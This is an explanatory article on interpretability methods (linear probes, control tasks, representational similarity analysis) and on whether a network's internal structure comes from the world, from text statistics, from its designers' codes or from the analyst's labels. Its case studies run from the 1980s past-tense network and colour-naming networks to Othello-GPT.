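# Where a Model's Internal Structure Comes From: Separating the World, Human Text and the Designer

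## Four possible sources of structure and the tools for comparing them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples. As the network turns an input into an output, it computes other long lists of numbers, called activations. Nobody assigns meanings to the activations in advance, but researchers who compare them for related inputs often find an order that people recognise. For example, the activations for similar emotions lie close together, and those for cities are arranged roughly as the cities are on a map. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, have described this order in many cases but have found it harder to explain where it comes from.

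The months of the year show the difficulty. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) examined two language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, which had learned from text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). They isolated the part of each model's activations that responds to month names and plotted it in two dimensions. The months lay on a circle in calendar order, with December beside January, although no one had programmed a calendar into either model.

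### Four candidates for one circle

The circle could reflect the fact that the year is a cycle. This would be *domain structure*, meaning relations that hold among things regardless of who describes them. The distances between cities are another example.

People also write about months in regular patterns. *Text structure* covers such patterns, above all co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months co-occur depends closely on the time between them. They also found the circle in static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from co-occurrence alone. A system can therefore form the circle with simpler computation than GPT-2's.

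A network's builders may have put the circle there. The *designer's representation* consists of the codes, categories, architecture and training targets they supply. Engineers who forecast sales or electricity demand often enter the month as a point on a circle, so that December and January get neighbouring values. Finding a circle inside such a network would not be a discovery. GPT-2's builders did not encode months this way, though they did choose its tokens, layers and training task.

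The last possible source of structure is the *analyst's scheme*, the set of labels, test items and measures that a researcher brings to a finished model. For example, several studies fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week and described the days as a continuous ring. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether any activations lie along the curve between the days. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, adding a clock time to a sentence moved a weekday's activation at most 6.3 degrees towards its neighbour, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, which means that the order of the days comes from the model but the continuous ring comes from the curve-fitting.

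If a model's internal structure matches the human calendar, that is weak evidence about where the structure came from, because all four possible sources would produce the match. They would all produce it because they are connected. The Earth's orbit produces the seasons, the seasons affect what people write, builders choose vocabularies that suit that writing, and researchers take their labels from the same calendar everyone uses.

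Researchers need to distinguish domain structure from text structure carefully, because a text-trained model learns about the world only through text. If the seasons changed but the training data stayed the same, training would produce the same model. To claim that a language model has learned the structure of a domain is therefore to claim that text preserves that structure accurately. Testing this requires cases where the facts differ from what writing patterns would suggest, such as two towns that are close together but that people rarely mention in the same sentence.

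### Activations and linear probes

A network computes in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's numbers, called activations, as its input. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, collect the activations at one layer in a table with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. A row, written *h* below, is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, has 28 layers, and *h* is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each token in a sentence has its own *h*, so a researcher must decide whether to use the *h* of one token or the average over all of them.

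A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding out whether *h* contains a given property. It computes

prediction = *w* · *h* + *b*

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The researcher fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* on labelled examples without changing the network. If the property being predicted is a category, the probe has one set of weights per category and picks the category with the highest score.

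The probe's score has to come from items it did not train on. GPT-2's smallest version gives each token 768 numbers, and there are only twelve months, so some set of weights will almost always reproduce any twelve values exactly, even random ones. Predicting held-out items is harder. The usual score is accuracy for categories and R² for quantities. R² equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared errors to the squared errors of always guessing the average. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a bad probe can score below 0.

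Even a good held-out score means little without a comparison. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, and held back a fifth of them for testing. A linear probe at layer 11 picked the right emotion 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A classifier that used weighted word counts, without the network, reached 54.6%. Word choice alone was therefore enough for most of the probe's accuracy, and the network's layers added nine points.

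Word counts are one form of raw-input control, which measures how well a probe could do using only the surface of the text. *Represented but misread* (2026), which examines whether a model's activations carry information about who wrote a text, compares its probes with four such baselines. Three are classifiers, one using short strings of characters, one using words and word pairs, and one using 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. The fourth is a probe on the averaged input embeddings, the vectors that the network looks up for each token before the first layer.

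Architecture can also improve a probe's accuracy, and probing an untrained copy of the network measures by how much. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper describes a similar test on a copy of BERT, a language model from Google, with random weights. Using the copy's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe could still predict to some extent whether the reviewer had liked the film. The network had not been trained, but its activations still contained a scrambled form of the input, which a probe can partly unscramble. Only accuracy above this level can be due to training.

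The remaining possible source is the probe, which may learn the task on its own instead of reading the answer from the activations. The classic check comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which studied probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. They trained the same kinds of probe to predict the random tags. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%.

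Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one, which is a good reason to distrust flexible probes even when they are highly accurate. Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4).

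*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task because a random tag stays with its word in every sentence, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. This makes the task little like language, and memorising is the best way to solve it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially with an untrained model. That should not happen if memorising depended on the probe alone, so selectivity must be partly a property of the activations. A simpler check, which *Represented but misread* also uses, is to shuffle the labels among the items. This leaves nothing to learn, so a held-out score above chance suggests a leak between the training and test data.

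Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and left a rich catalogue of information present in activations. They urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information, since a network may never use it.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares whole arrangements of representations, whereas a probe looks for one labelled property at a time. RSA began in psychology. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that things that resemble each other should have mental representations that resemble each other, though the representation of a square need not itself be square. They called this a second-order isomorphism. In their experiment, people judged how alike the shapes of American states were, once from the names alone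 and once from drawn outlines, and the two sets of judgements largely agreed. *Renewing the respect for similarity* contrasts this idea with first-order isomorphism, in which each representation resembles its own object, and argues that the first-order view only postpones the problem.

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, turned the idea into a working method for neuroscience. They wanted to test computer models against recordings of brain activity, but a model's units do not correspond one to one with a recording's channels, and nobody knows which to compare with which. Comparing distances avoids this problem, because a table of the distances between representations of dog, wolf and car has the same rows and columns for any two systems, however different they are inside.

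As Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe it, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Present the same items to both systems and record the response to each item.
2. Within each system, compute the distance between the responses to every pair of items. A popular choice is 1 minus the correlation between the two responses; ordinary straight-line distance is another. The result is the dissimilarity matrix.
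3. Correlate the two matrices, entry by entry. Each pair of items counts once, so *n* items give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entries. Rank correlation is the safer choice when there is no reason to expect a straight-line relation between the two sets of distances.
4. Shuffle the item labels of one matrix many times and recompute the correlation, to see how often a random arrangement does as well.

One of the two matrices can contain the distances that a theory predicts, which a researcher then correlates with the measured ones. Centred kernel alignment, a method closely related to RSA and common in machine learning, compares matrices of similarities rather than distances.

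RSA and probes can disagree about the same activations. A probe may succeed by finding one direction, among thousands, along which the activations differ only slightly. RSA uses distances that add up the differences along all directions, so a property that is easy to decode may hardly affect the dissimilarity matrix.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. The first column of numbers gives the model's distances between four words. The next two columns are candidate matrices, with 0 for "same" and 1 for "different". The last column gives distances that a researcher might compute from co-occurrence.

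| Pair | Model | Kind | Word length | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| dog–car | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| dog–bus | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| wolf–car | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| wolf–bus | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| car–bus | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model's distances correlate with kind at about 0.97 and with word length at about −0.09. The model seems to separate animals from vehicles regardless of word length, but four words are far too few to confirm this. There are only three ways to split four words into two pairs, so a random relabelling matches the real result one time in three. Published studies use dozens or hundreds of items for this reason.

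### When the candidates overlap

In the table, kind and word length have a correlation of exactly zero, so they are easy to tell apart. If the words were dog, cat, truck and train instead, the two candidate matrices would be identical, because both animals have three letters and both vehicles have five. Any model distances would then fit both candidates equally well. The researcher would have to choose different words, because no statistic can fix this.

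Most real candidates overlap in part. The text column correlates with the model at 0.89, which on its own would make a respectable case for text structure. But it also correlates with kind at 0.92. Partial correlation estimates how far two matrices agree once a third has had its say. For the model (M) and text (T), with kind (K) held fixed, the formula is

(r(M,T) − r(M,K) × r(T,K)) / √((1 − r(M,K)²) × (1 − r(T,K)²))

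The top line takes the correlation between model and text and subtracts the part expected from their correlations with kind. You can get the same partial correlation by predicting both the model's distances and the text distances from kind, then correlating the errors. Here the expected part is 0.97 × 0.92, or 0.89, which equals the correlation between model and text, so the partial correlation is zero. When text is held fixed instead, the model still correlates with kind at 0.82. On these figures, text fits the model only to the extent that it sorts words by kind.

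Partial correlation removes only what the control matrix captures. Suppose a researcher measures text structure by counting how often words appear within five places of each other, but the model has learned from patterns that run across whole documents. The influence of text that the count misses stays in the data and raises the partial correlation for whichever other source it resembles. A finding that domain structure remains after controlling for text therefore depends on how good the measure of text was. The choice of test items alone can also raise or lower an RSA score.

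### Changing one source at a time

Correlations of either kind compare existing structures. A stronger design is to change one source, keep the other three fixed, and check whether the structure in the activations changes to match.

An experimenter could swap the words "April" and "September" throughout a body of text and train the same network on it from scratch. The calendar, architecture, test words and plotting method would all stay the same. If the circle comes from the structure of the text, "September" should now sit between "March" and "May". A predicted move like this is better evidence than the circle disappearing, which almost any damage to the training data might cause.

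Karkada and colleagues took the co-occurrence statistics of English Wikipedia for 25,000 words, deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another, and computed static embeddings from what remained. The circle survived, with the months in the right order (they left "May" out of the plot). Co-occurrence could still be the source, because the deletion left plenty of information about the seasons in place. For example, "ski" still appeared more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" more often near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The survival of a structure after a deletion therefore rules out a source only if the deletion removed all of that source.

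Each source requires a different kind of change. The analyst's scheme is the easiest to vary, since new labels, new test items or another distance measure require no retraining. Varying the designer's representation means altering the input codes or the training targets and training again. Researchers can't change the world, but they can invent a domain, or study a network that has learned from the domain without any human text.

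Most research groups cannot afford to retrain a large language model for every comparison. They usually use models or items that already differ in one respect, and then have to argue that nothing else important differs. Experimenters don't need this argument when they use small networks with hand-coded inputs, because they can change a single code and retrain within minutes.

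## Early networks whose inputs were coded by hand

Before a network can process a verb or a colour, someone has to turn it into numbers. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers often wrote these codes by hand and decided what each input unit stood for. A network tends to respond similarly to items with similar codes, so a designer who gives similar codes to verbs that behave alike supplies some of what the network would otherwise have to learn.

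Researchers long disputed how much the input code contributed when a network learned English past tenses. Critics attributed the network's success to the way its designers had coded the verbs. In later experiments, researchers gave networks the same colour task in several codes and measured whether the networks' activations ended up alike.

### From a verb to Wickelfeatures

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1985), David Rumelhart and James McClelland wanted to show that a network could form past tenses without storing a rule. They compared this to a honeycomb, which contains no plan of its pattern and gets its regular shape from balls of wax pressing against each other. Their report became a chapter in a 1986 book on connectionism, the attempt to explain thought through networks of simple units instead of symbols and rules.

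Their network has 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's base form and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Every input unit connects directly to every output unit, and each unit is either on or off. An output unit *i* adds up the weights *w* from the input units that are on:

net(i) = Σ w(i,j) × a(j)

Here a(j) is 1 if input unit *j* is on and 0 if it is off. The unit then switches on with probability

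p(i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net(i) − θ(i)) / T))

where θ is the unit's threshold and *T* sets how random its response is. All weights start at zero. When a unit is off but should be on, training raises the weights from the active inputs by 1 and lowers the threshold by 1. When it is on but should be off, training does the reverse.

Verbs vary in length, but the number of input units is fixed, so Rumelhart and McClelland began with a 1969 proposal by the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren to describe a word as a set of overlapping triples. Each triple, or Wickelphone, consists of a sound and its two neighbours. "Came", which they write as /kAm/, becomes #kA, kAm and Am#, where # marks the edge of the word. For nearly all words, the triples fit together in only one way, so their order doesn't need to be recorded.

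Rumelhart and McClelland described every sound by four properties, because giving each triple of sounds its own unit would not have worked. The 35 sounds form 42,875 possible triples, and connecting that many inputs to that many outputs takes almost two billion weights. The network also could not have applied what it learned about one triple to a similar one. In their scheme, /k/ is an interrupted consonant, a stop, made at the back of the mouth and voiceless. The vowel /A/ is low, front and long, and /m/ is an interrupted consonant, nasal, front and voiced.

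A Wickelfeature combines one property from each of the three sounds in a triple. To save units, Rumelhart and McClelland kept only the combinations that describe the two outer sounds on the same dimension, such as place with place. For kAm, four of these are:

| /k/ | /A/ | /m/ |
|---|---|---|
| interrupted | vowel | interrupted |
| stop | vowel | nasal |
| back | vowel | front |
| voiceless | vowel | voiced |

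Twelve more units replace "vowel" with "low", "front" or "long", for a total of sixteen. The other two triples in "came" also switch on sixteen units each, so the word switches on at most 48 of the 460 units. The base form "come" goes through the same steps with a different vowel in the middle. Many words share these units. For example, the unit in the first row also switches on for "map", which has a vowel between two interrupted consonants.

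Finally, Rumelhart and McClelland blurred the code. For each active Wickelfeature, they also switched on most of the others that matched it in the middle sound and one neighbour. This made the codes for similar words overlap even more, so that the network would generalise faster.

### What the network learned

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, presenting each one ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, about four-fifths of them regular, and ran through the whole set 190 more times.

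The network went through three stages that resemble those of children. It did well on the first ten verbs. Once training included the new verbs, it began to favour regularised forms such as "comed" for verbs it had previously handled well, and this lasted for about twenty passes. It then slowly returned to the correct irregular forms. By the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

Rumelhart and McClelland explained the dip with a small network of eight inputs and eight outputs. Each of its 18 patterns switches on three units, one of which is unit 7 or unit 8. The rule is to copy the pattern but swap 7 and 8, except for the pattern 1, 4, 7, which should stay the same. After 500 passes, output unit 7 has a weight of 71 from input 1, 70 from input 4 and −92 from input 7. For the exception these add up to 49, which switches the unit on about 96% of the time. For the regular pattern 1,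 5, 7, the weight from input 5 is −28, so the sum is −49 and the unit usually stays off, as the rule requires. Only inputs 1 and 4 together can outweigh the negative weight from input 7. The network needs many passes to learn these weights because only one pattern in 18 is an exception, and until then it applies the rule to that pattern too.

The full network also got over 90% of the output features right on 86 verbs it had never seen. In a harder test, where it could produce any string of sounds, the correct past tense was among its strong responses for 60 of the 72 regular verbs. It produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", alongside "weeped" and "clinged". But it also made errors such as "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour".

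### How much was in the code

Rumelhart and McClelland openly designed the code with English past tenses in mind. They wrote that its features had to provide "a convenient basis for capturing the regularities" of those tenses.

The regular past-tense ending depends on the last sound of the verb: a "t" sound after most voiceless consonants ("walked"), a "d" sound after most voiced consonants and vowels ("jogged"), and an extra syllable after "t" or "d" ("sweated"). The code includes voicing as one of its four dimensions and reserves 100 of its 460 units for sounds at the end of a word. A condition such as "the last sound is voiceless" therefore corresponds to a small group of input units before training starts, and the network only has to learn which output units go with that group. With one unit per triple, it would have had to learn the ending separately for each of the many ways a verb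 can end.

Lachter and Bever (1988) criticized connectionist models in *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning*, one of two long critiques published in *Cognition* that year. They argued that recent models had rule-based linguistic representations built in, and that similar models used arbitrary devices to mimic the effect of rules. They thought such networks were good at forming associations between structures, but that the structures had to come from somewhere else.

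The units for voicing and word endings fit this charge well. They made the rule simple to state, but they didn't encode which verbs are irregular, or that "weep" belongs with "sleep" and "keep". The network had to learn that from the verb pairs. It also had to learn which ending goes with which final sound, since all its weights started at zero.

The designers also chose the training schedule. The network began to regularise on the eleventh pass, exactly when they added 410 verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledged that their schedule exaggerated how abruptly children's vocabularies grow, though they pointed out that the growth is explosive at some point. A different schedule might not have produced the three stages, so the stages are weaker evidence about the network than its responses to verbs it was not trained on.

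The other critique, Pinker and Prince's *On Language and Connectionism*, called the model "a tour de force" but made eight criticisms of it. One was that the network cannot represent certain words, because it treats a word as a set of triples, and a set does not record how often each triple occurs. For example, the invented words "nana" and "nanana" would get the same code if all their vowels sounded alike, since both contain only #na, nan, ana and na#. Rumelhart and McClelland knew that two words could in principle share a code but had not encountered this problem among their verbs.

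Pinker and Prince also objected that the network can learn rules found in no human language. Its architecture helps explain why. When a person turns "kick" into "kicked", the original word stays intact and gains an ending. The network has no operation for copying, so it has to learn to reproduce the stem just as it learns to add the ending. Nothing in its design makes copying a sound easier than replacing it with another. Errors like "membled" are what one would expect from a system that usually copies the stem but isn't guaranteed to.

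Lachter and Bever objected that the code contained too much linguistics, while several of Pinker and Prince's criticisms were that it lacked things a linguist would have included. Both can be right, because the code captured very useful information about the ends of verbs but could not represent a whole verb well.

Some of the network's successes also favour neither side. For example, preschool children often leave a verb unchanged if it already ends in "t" or "d", and so did the network. Pinker and Prince replied that rule-based theories explain this equally well.

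### Replacing the code

If the criticisms applied only to Wickelfeatures, a network with a better code should escape them. MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991) built such a network in *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, with a new code for the sounds, more verbs and a fuller range of verb forms. They trained it with backpropagation, a learning method that also works for networks with layers between input and output. They reported that the new code resolved the criticisms of the old one and that the network learned the past tense much better, with realistic word frequencies. In additional simulations it dealt with forms like "ated" and with homonyms. Homonyms are hard for a network that receives only sounds, because words like "ring" and "wring" sound the same but have different past tenses, "rang" and "wrung".

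This shows that a network can learn past tenses without Wickelfeatures, but not how much the code mattered, because MacWhinney and Leinbach changed four things at once. To find out, they would have had to train their new network on the same verbs with the old code. The new code was also phonological, and its designers knew which properties of sounds are important in language, so Lachter and Bever could still say that the network depended on somebody else's linguistic analysis.

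The new network could not model children's early correct use of irregular verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland had reproduced this stage by first training their network on ten verbs, most of them irregular, so it may have been a product of their training schedule. The two networks differ in so many ways that this is hard to confirm.

Later networks improved further. *Rules or Connections?* (Daugherty and Seidenberg, 1992) described one that produced both regular and irregular forms and generalised well. But better networks could not end the argument, because the critics were asking how people learn the past tense. Pinker and Prince (1988) had written in an online exchange about their paper that they made no claim about what such networks can learn in principle.

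In 2002 McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* compared the predictions of two accounts of how people form the past tense. Steven Pinker and his colleagues held that people have a rule system alongside a memory for words. If so, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it uniformly, whatever a verb sounds like or means, and brain damage should be able to impair the rule system separately. Connectionists predicted the opposite on all three points. The evidence on these points comes from children and patients, so it doesn't depend on how a network's inputs are coded.

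### One colour task in four codes

A cleaner test would change only the code. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, did this with colours. They took 627 colour samples, each with measurements of how much light it reflects at different wavelengths, and trained small networks to sort them into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In the first experiment they coded every sample in four ways:

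| Code | Input units | What the units contain |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Readings at 12 wavelengths, scaled to between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | 96 | The same readings as eight-digit binary numbers |
| Gaussian | 60 | Each reading spread over five units, with those nearest its value most active |
| Sequential | 3 | The digits of the sample's position in the list |

For each code, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks from different random starting weights, twenty in total. Each network had three units in its hidden layer, the layer between input and output. They compared the networks by correlating the distances between activations in one network with those in another, an early version of representational similarity analysis.

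Networks with the same input code formed very similar representations, with all correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with the real, binary and Gaussian codes were above 0.8, while their correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that networks can form similar representations even when their "sensory systems" differ.

Laakso and Cottrell intended the four codes to differ and expected little correlation between them. But the distances between samples in the real and Gaussian codes correlated at nearly 1, and those in the binary code correlated with both at about 0.6. So three of the four codes already arranged the samples similarly before any training.

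The sequential code is the real test because it was almost uncorrelated with the others. It contains no measurements of light. A network could learn from it only because the list was sorted by colour, with 115 reds first, then 120 yellows and so on. Sample 345, for example, has the code 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, and its neighbours in the list mostly have similar codes and the same colour. The code therefore roughly indicates a sample's colour.

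In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell used only the real code, now with all 61 wavelength readings, and a version of the sequential code. For each code, they trained one network of each size from one to ten hidden units, plus ten more with five hidden units, making forty networks in total. The networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the others, size made little difference, and networks of different sizes that shared a code correlated at 0.93 on average.

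The networks had reorganised the samples rather than simply copying their arrangement in the input, and they had done so in nearly the same way. For the real code, distances in the hidden layer correlated with distances in the input at only 0.23. If two networks resembled each other only because both resembled the same input, their expected correlation would be 0.23 × 0.23, or about 0.05.

But the correlation between the two codes was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was most likely because they had trained these networks for less time, which may be right. They concluded only that networks with different codes can form similar representations, and for these two codes the similarity was weak. They published a longer study in 2000. Townsend (2023) repeated its experiments with similar results, and reports in *Representation in Neural Networks* that the sequential networks were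 also the exception in the 2000 study.

### The argument with Fodor and Lepore

Laakso and Cottrell had a philosophical reason for this work. The philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed that the content of a thought is a position in a space of neural activations, with similar concepts close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this only makes sense if two people have the same space. People differ in their neurons and connections, so the dimensions of their spaces differ too. To match one person's dimensions to another's, we would have to know what each dimension means, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

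Laakso and Cottrell answered that comparing representations does not require matching the dimensions of their spaces. They accepted that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations, but argued that these relations can be compared. The distances between representations in one space can be correlated with those in another, even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions, and rotating, shifting or rescaling a space does not affect the correlation. The networks with different input codes stood in for species with different sense organs.

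This answers the objection about dimensions, but it requires the researcher to know which point in one system corresponds to which point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell knew this because all their networks had received the same 627 samples. Townsend cites Garzón's 2003 objection that people acquire the same concepts from different examples, and so have no shared set of samples. Townsend's solution is to average the activations for each category and compare the distances between the averages, so that two systems don't need to share any examples. But somebody still has to decide that "red" in one system is the same category as "red" in the other, which is close to Fodor and Lepore's original question.

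### When the labels produce the agreement

If networks with truly different codes agree, their agreement cannot come from the code, but it could still come from something else the designer chose. All of Laakso and Cottrell's networks learned the same five colour categories, which people had chosen and used to label the samples.

Shared labels alone can produce a very high correlation. If a network places all reds at one point in its hidden layer, all yellows at another and so on, with the five points equally far apart, then the distance between two samples is zero when they share a label and a fixed value when they don't. The distances in any two such networks would correlate at exactly 1, regardless of their inputs or what else they had learned about colour.

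Townsend's networks for recognising faces show that something like this happens in practice. He used two sets of photographs, one with 10 people (CAFE) and one with 15 (Yale), and trained networks to say who was in each picture. Besides correlating the distances between all images, he correlated the distances between the average activations for different people and, separately, the distances between images of the same person:

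| Photographs | Hidden units | All images | Between people | Within one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFE | 80 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Yale | 80 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| CAFE | 5 to 25 | 0.83 | 0.07 | below 0.1 |
| Yale | 5 to 25 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The networks with small hidden layers differed almost completely in which people they represented as similar. They did all group each person's pictures together and apart from everyone else's, as the labels required. The networks look similar if one considers only the correlation for all images, the measure that Laakso and Cottrell used.

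The larger networks did match one another in which people they represented as alike, although the labels did not require this. The match must have come from the photographs or from the way such networks learn. It is unclear whether people would see the same likenesses. Townsend printed the pairs of faces that one network placed closest together and furthest apart, and doubted that people would agree with its ordering.

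Output labels can also affect how a researcher describes a network. Churchland often discussed a face-recognition network by Garrison Cottrell and a colleague, whose hidden layer had separate regions for male and female faces. Its designers had given it output units for male and female. Townsend's networks, which had one output unit per person and none for gender, did not necessarily separate men from women, which suggests that the division in Cottrell's network came from its designers. However, Townsend found that the hidden layer of Cottrell's network had first learned to reproduce the photographs without labels, and that the labels then trained only the connections from the hidden layer to the output. If so, the photographs alone had made male and female faces separable, and the labels determined only where the boundary went.

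### Changing the task and keeping the code

Townsend also kept the inputs the same and changed the labels, which Laakso and Cottrell had not done. He used the same 627 colour samples, which come from the Munsell system, a standard scheme that describes colours as people perceive them. Some of his networks learned to name the hue of a sample, others its lightness and others its saturation. He repeated this with another 1,269 Munsell samples, measured at 421 wavelengths instead of 61. In total he trained 660 networks, with up to 25 hidden units.

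The hidden layers of networks trained on the same data had average correlations between 0.78 and 0.96 when the networks had learned the same task, but correlated at only 0.07 to 0.57 when they had learned different tasks. Changing the labels while keeping the input coding fixed was enough to rearrange the hidden layer, so the labels are a major source of its structure.

Each category had its own output unit, so the labels did not encode that blue is closer to green than to yellow, or that the lightness levels have an order. Yet the distances between categories were even more similar across networks than the distances between samples, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.98. The small face networks, which also varied in size, had shown no such similarity. The shared arrangement of the categories most likely comes from the light that the samples reflect. When Townsend averaged the input readings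 for each category, the distances between these averages correlated with those in the hidden layer at 0.76 to 0.88. It seems that the labels determined which samples were grouped together, and the measured light largely determined how the groups were arranged.

Townsend also found that the arrangement matched human colour judgements as the Munsell system describes them. This links the arrangement to the structure of the domain without relying on text. But the makers of the Munsell system spaced its colours according to human perception, so a network trained on them learns from a selection that already reflects how people see.

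The input code also changed very little in these experiments. Networks trained on the two sets of samples agreed well on the colours the sets shared (0.90 for hue, 0.95 for lightness and 0.75 for saturation). But both sets describe a colour by its reflectance at a series of wavelengths, and differ mainly in how finely they measure it. A stronger test would encode the same light very differently, for example as the responses of the three types of colour receptor in the human eye.

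## Othello boards and sentence trees: when the probe's labels decide the answer

Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, takes arbitrary symbols as input, unlike the networks in the previous section, whose input codes described sounds or colours. If its activations represent the board, the designers did not supply that representation through the input. But researchers who look for it have to choose labels for the board's squares, and two sensible choices led them to different conclusions about how the network stores the board.

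### A network that learns from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change several squares, some of them far from the new disc, so a list of moves does not directly show who owns which square.

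In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2, on such lists. It has eight layers and uses 512 numbers per token. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four, which hold discs at the start. All weights began at random values, so the network started with no information that C4 is next to C5, and its input never included a board, disc colours or rules.

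Li and colleagues used two training sets. The championship set came from about 140,000 games between human players, and the synthetic set consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves. The synthetic set is more useful for tracing where structure comes from, because it contains no human writing or strategy.

After training on the synthetic games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% after training on the championship games and 93.29% without training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained again. The error rate on the usual test games was still 0.02%.

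### Linear probes fail on black and white

The obvious labels for a square are black, white and empty. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to predict them, and also nonlinear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer. These are the lowest error rates they found at any layer:

| Othello-GPT | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
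| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes did much better on the trained networks but failed on the untrained one, which suggests that they were not simply computing the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same synthetic-game network but labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Their linear probes never exceeded 75.0% accuracy with the black and white labels. With "mine" and "yours", accuracy was 90.9% at the first layer, 99% at the fifth and 99.6% at the seventh. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023),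 in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer copy and found a similar gap, with a best accuracy of 75.8% for black and white and 99.5% for "mine" and "yours".

### Why the new labels work

The start of a game is enough to show the difference. D4 and E5 begin black, and D5 and E4 begin white. Black opens at C5, which turns D5 black. White replies at E6, which traps E5 and turns it white. The two labelling schemes then describe C5 and E5 as follows:

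| Square | When | Disc | Next to move | Relative label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | After black's move | Black | White | Yours |
| C5 | After white's reply | Black | Black | Mine |
| E5 | After black's move | Black | White | Yours |
| E5 | After white's reply | White | Black | Yours |

The disc on C5 keeps its colour throughout while its relative label changes, and the reverse happens on E5. Suppose the network stores each square's relative label as a number *m*, which is 1 for mine and −1 for yours. A linear probe can read *m* directly.

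To recover the colour, a probe also needs to know whose turn it is. Let *t* be 1 when black moves next and −1 when white does. A disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1. But a linear probe can't multiply *m* by *t*. It can only compute a weighted sum:

score = *a* × *m* + *b* × *t* + *k*

A disc is black when *m* and *t* are both 1 or both −1, and white when one is 1 and the other −1. A linear probe's scores for the two black cases average *k*, and so do its scores for the two white cases. No cutoff can therefore put both black cases on one side and both white cases on the other, whatever the weights. A nonlinear probe can combine *m* and *t* to distinguish black from white, and Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspected that the original nonlinear probes had learned to do this.

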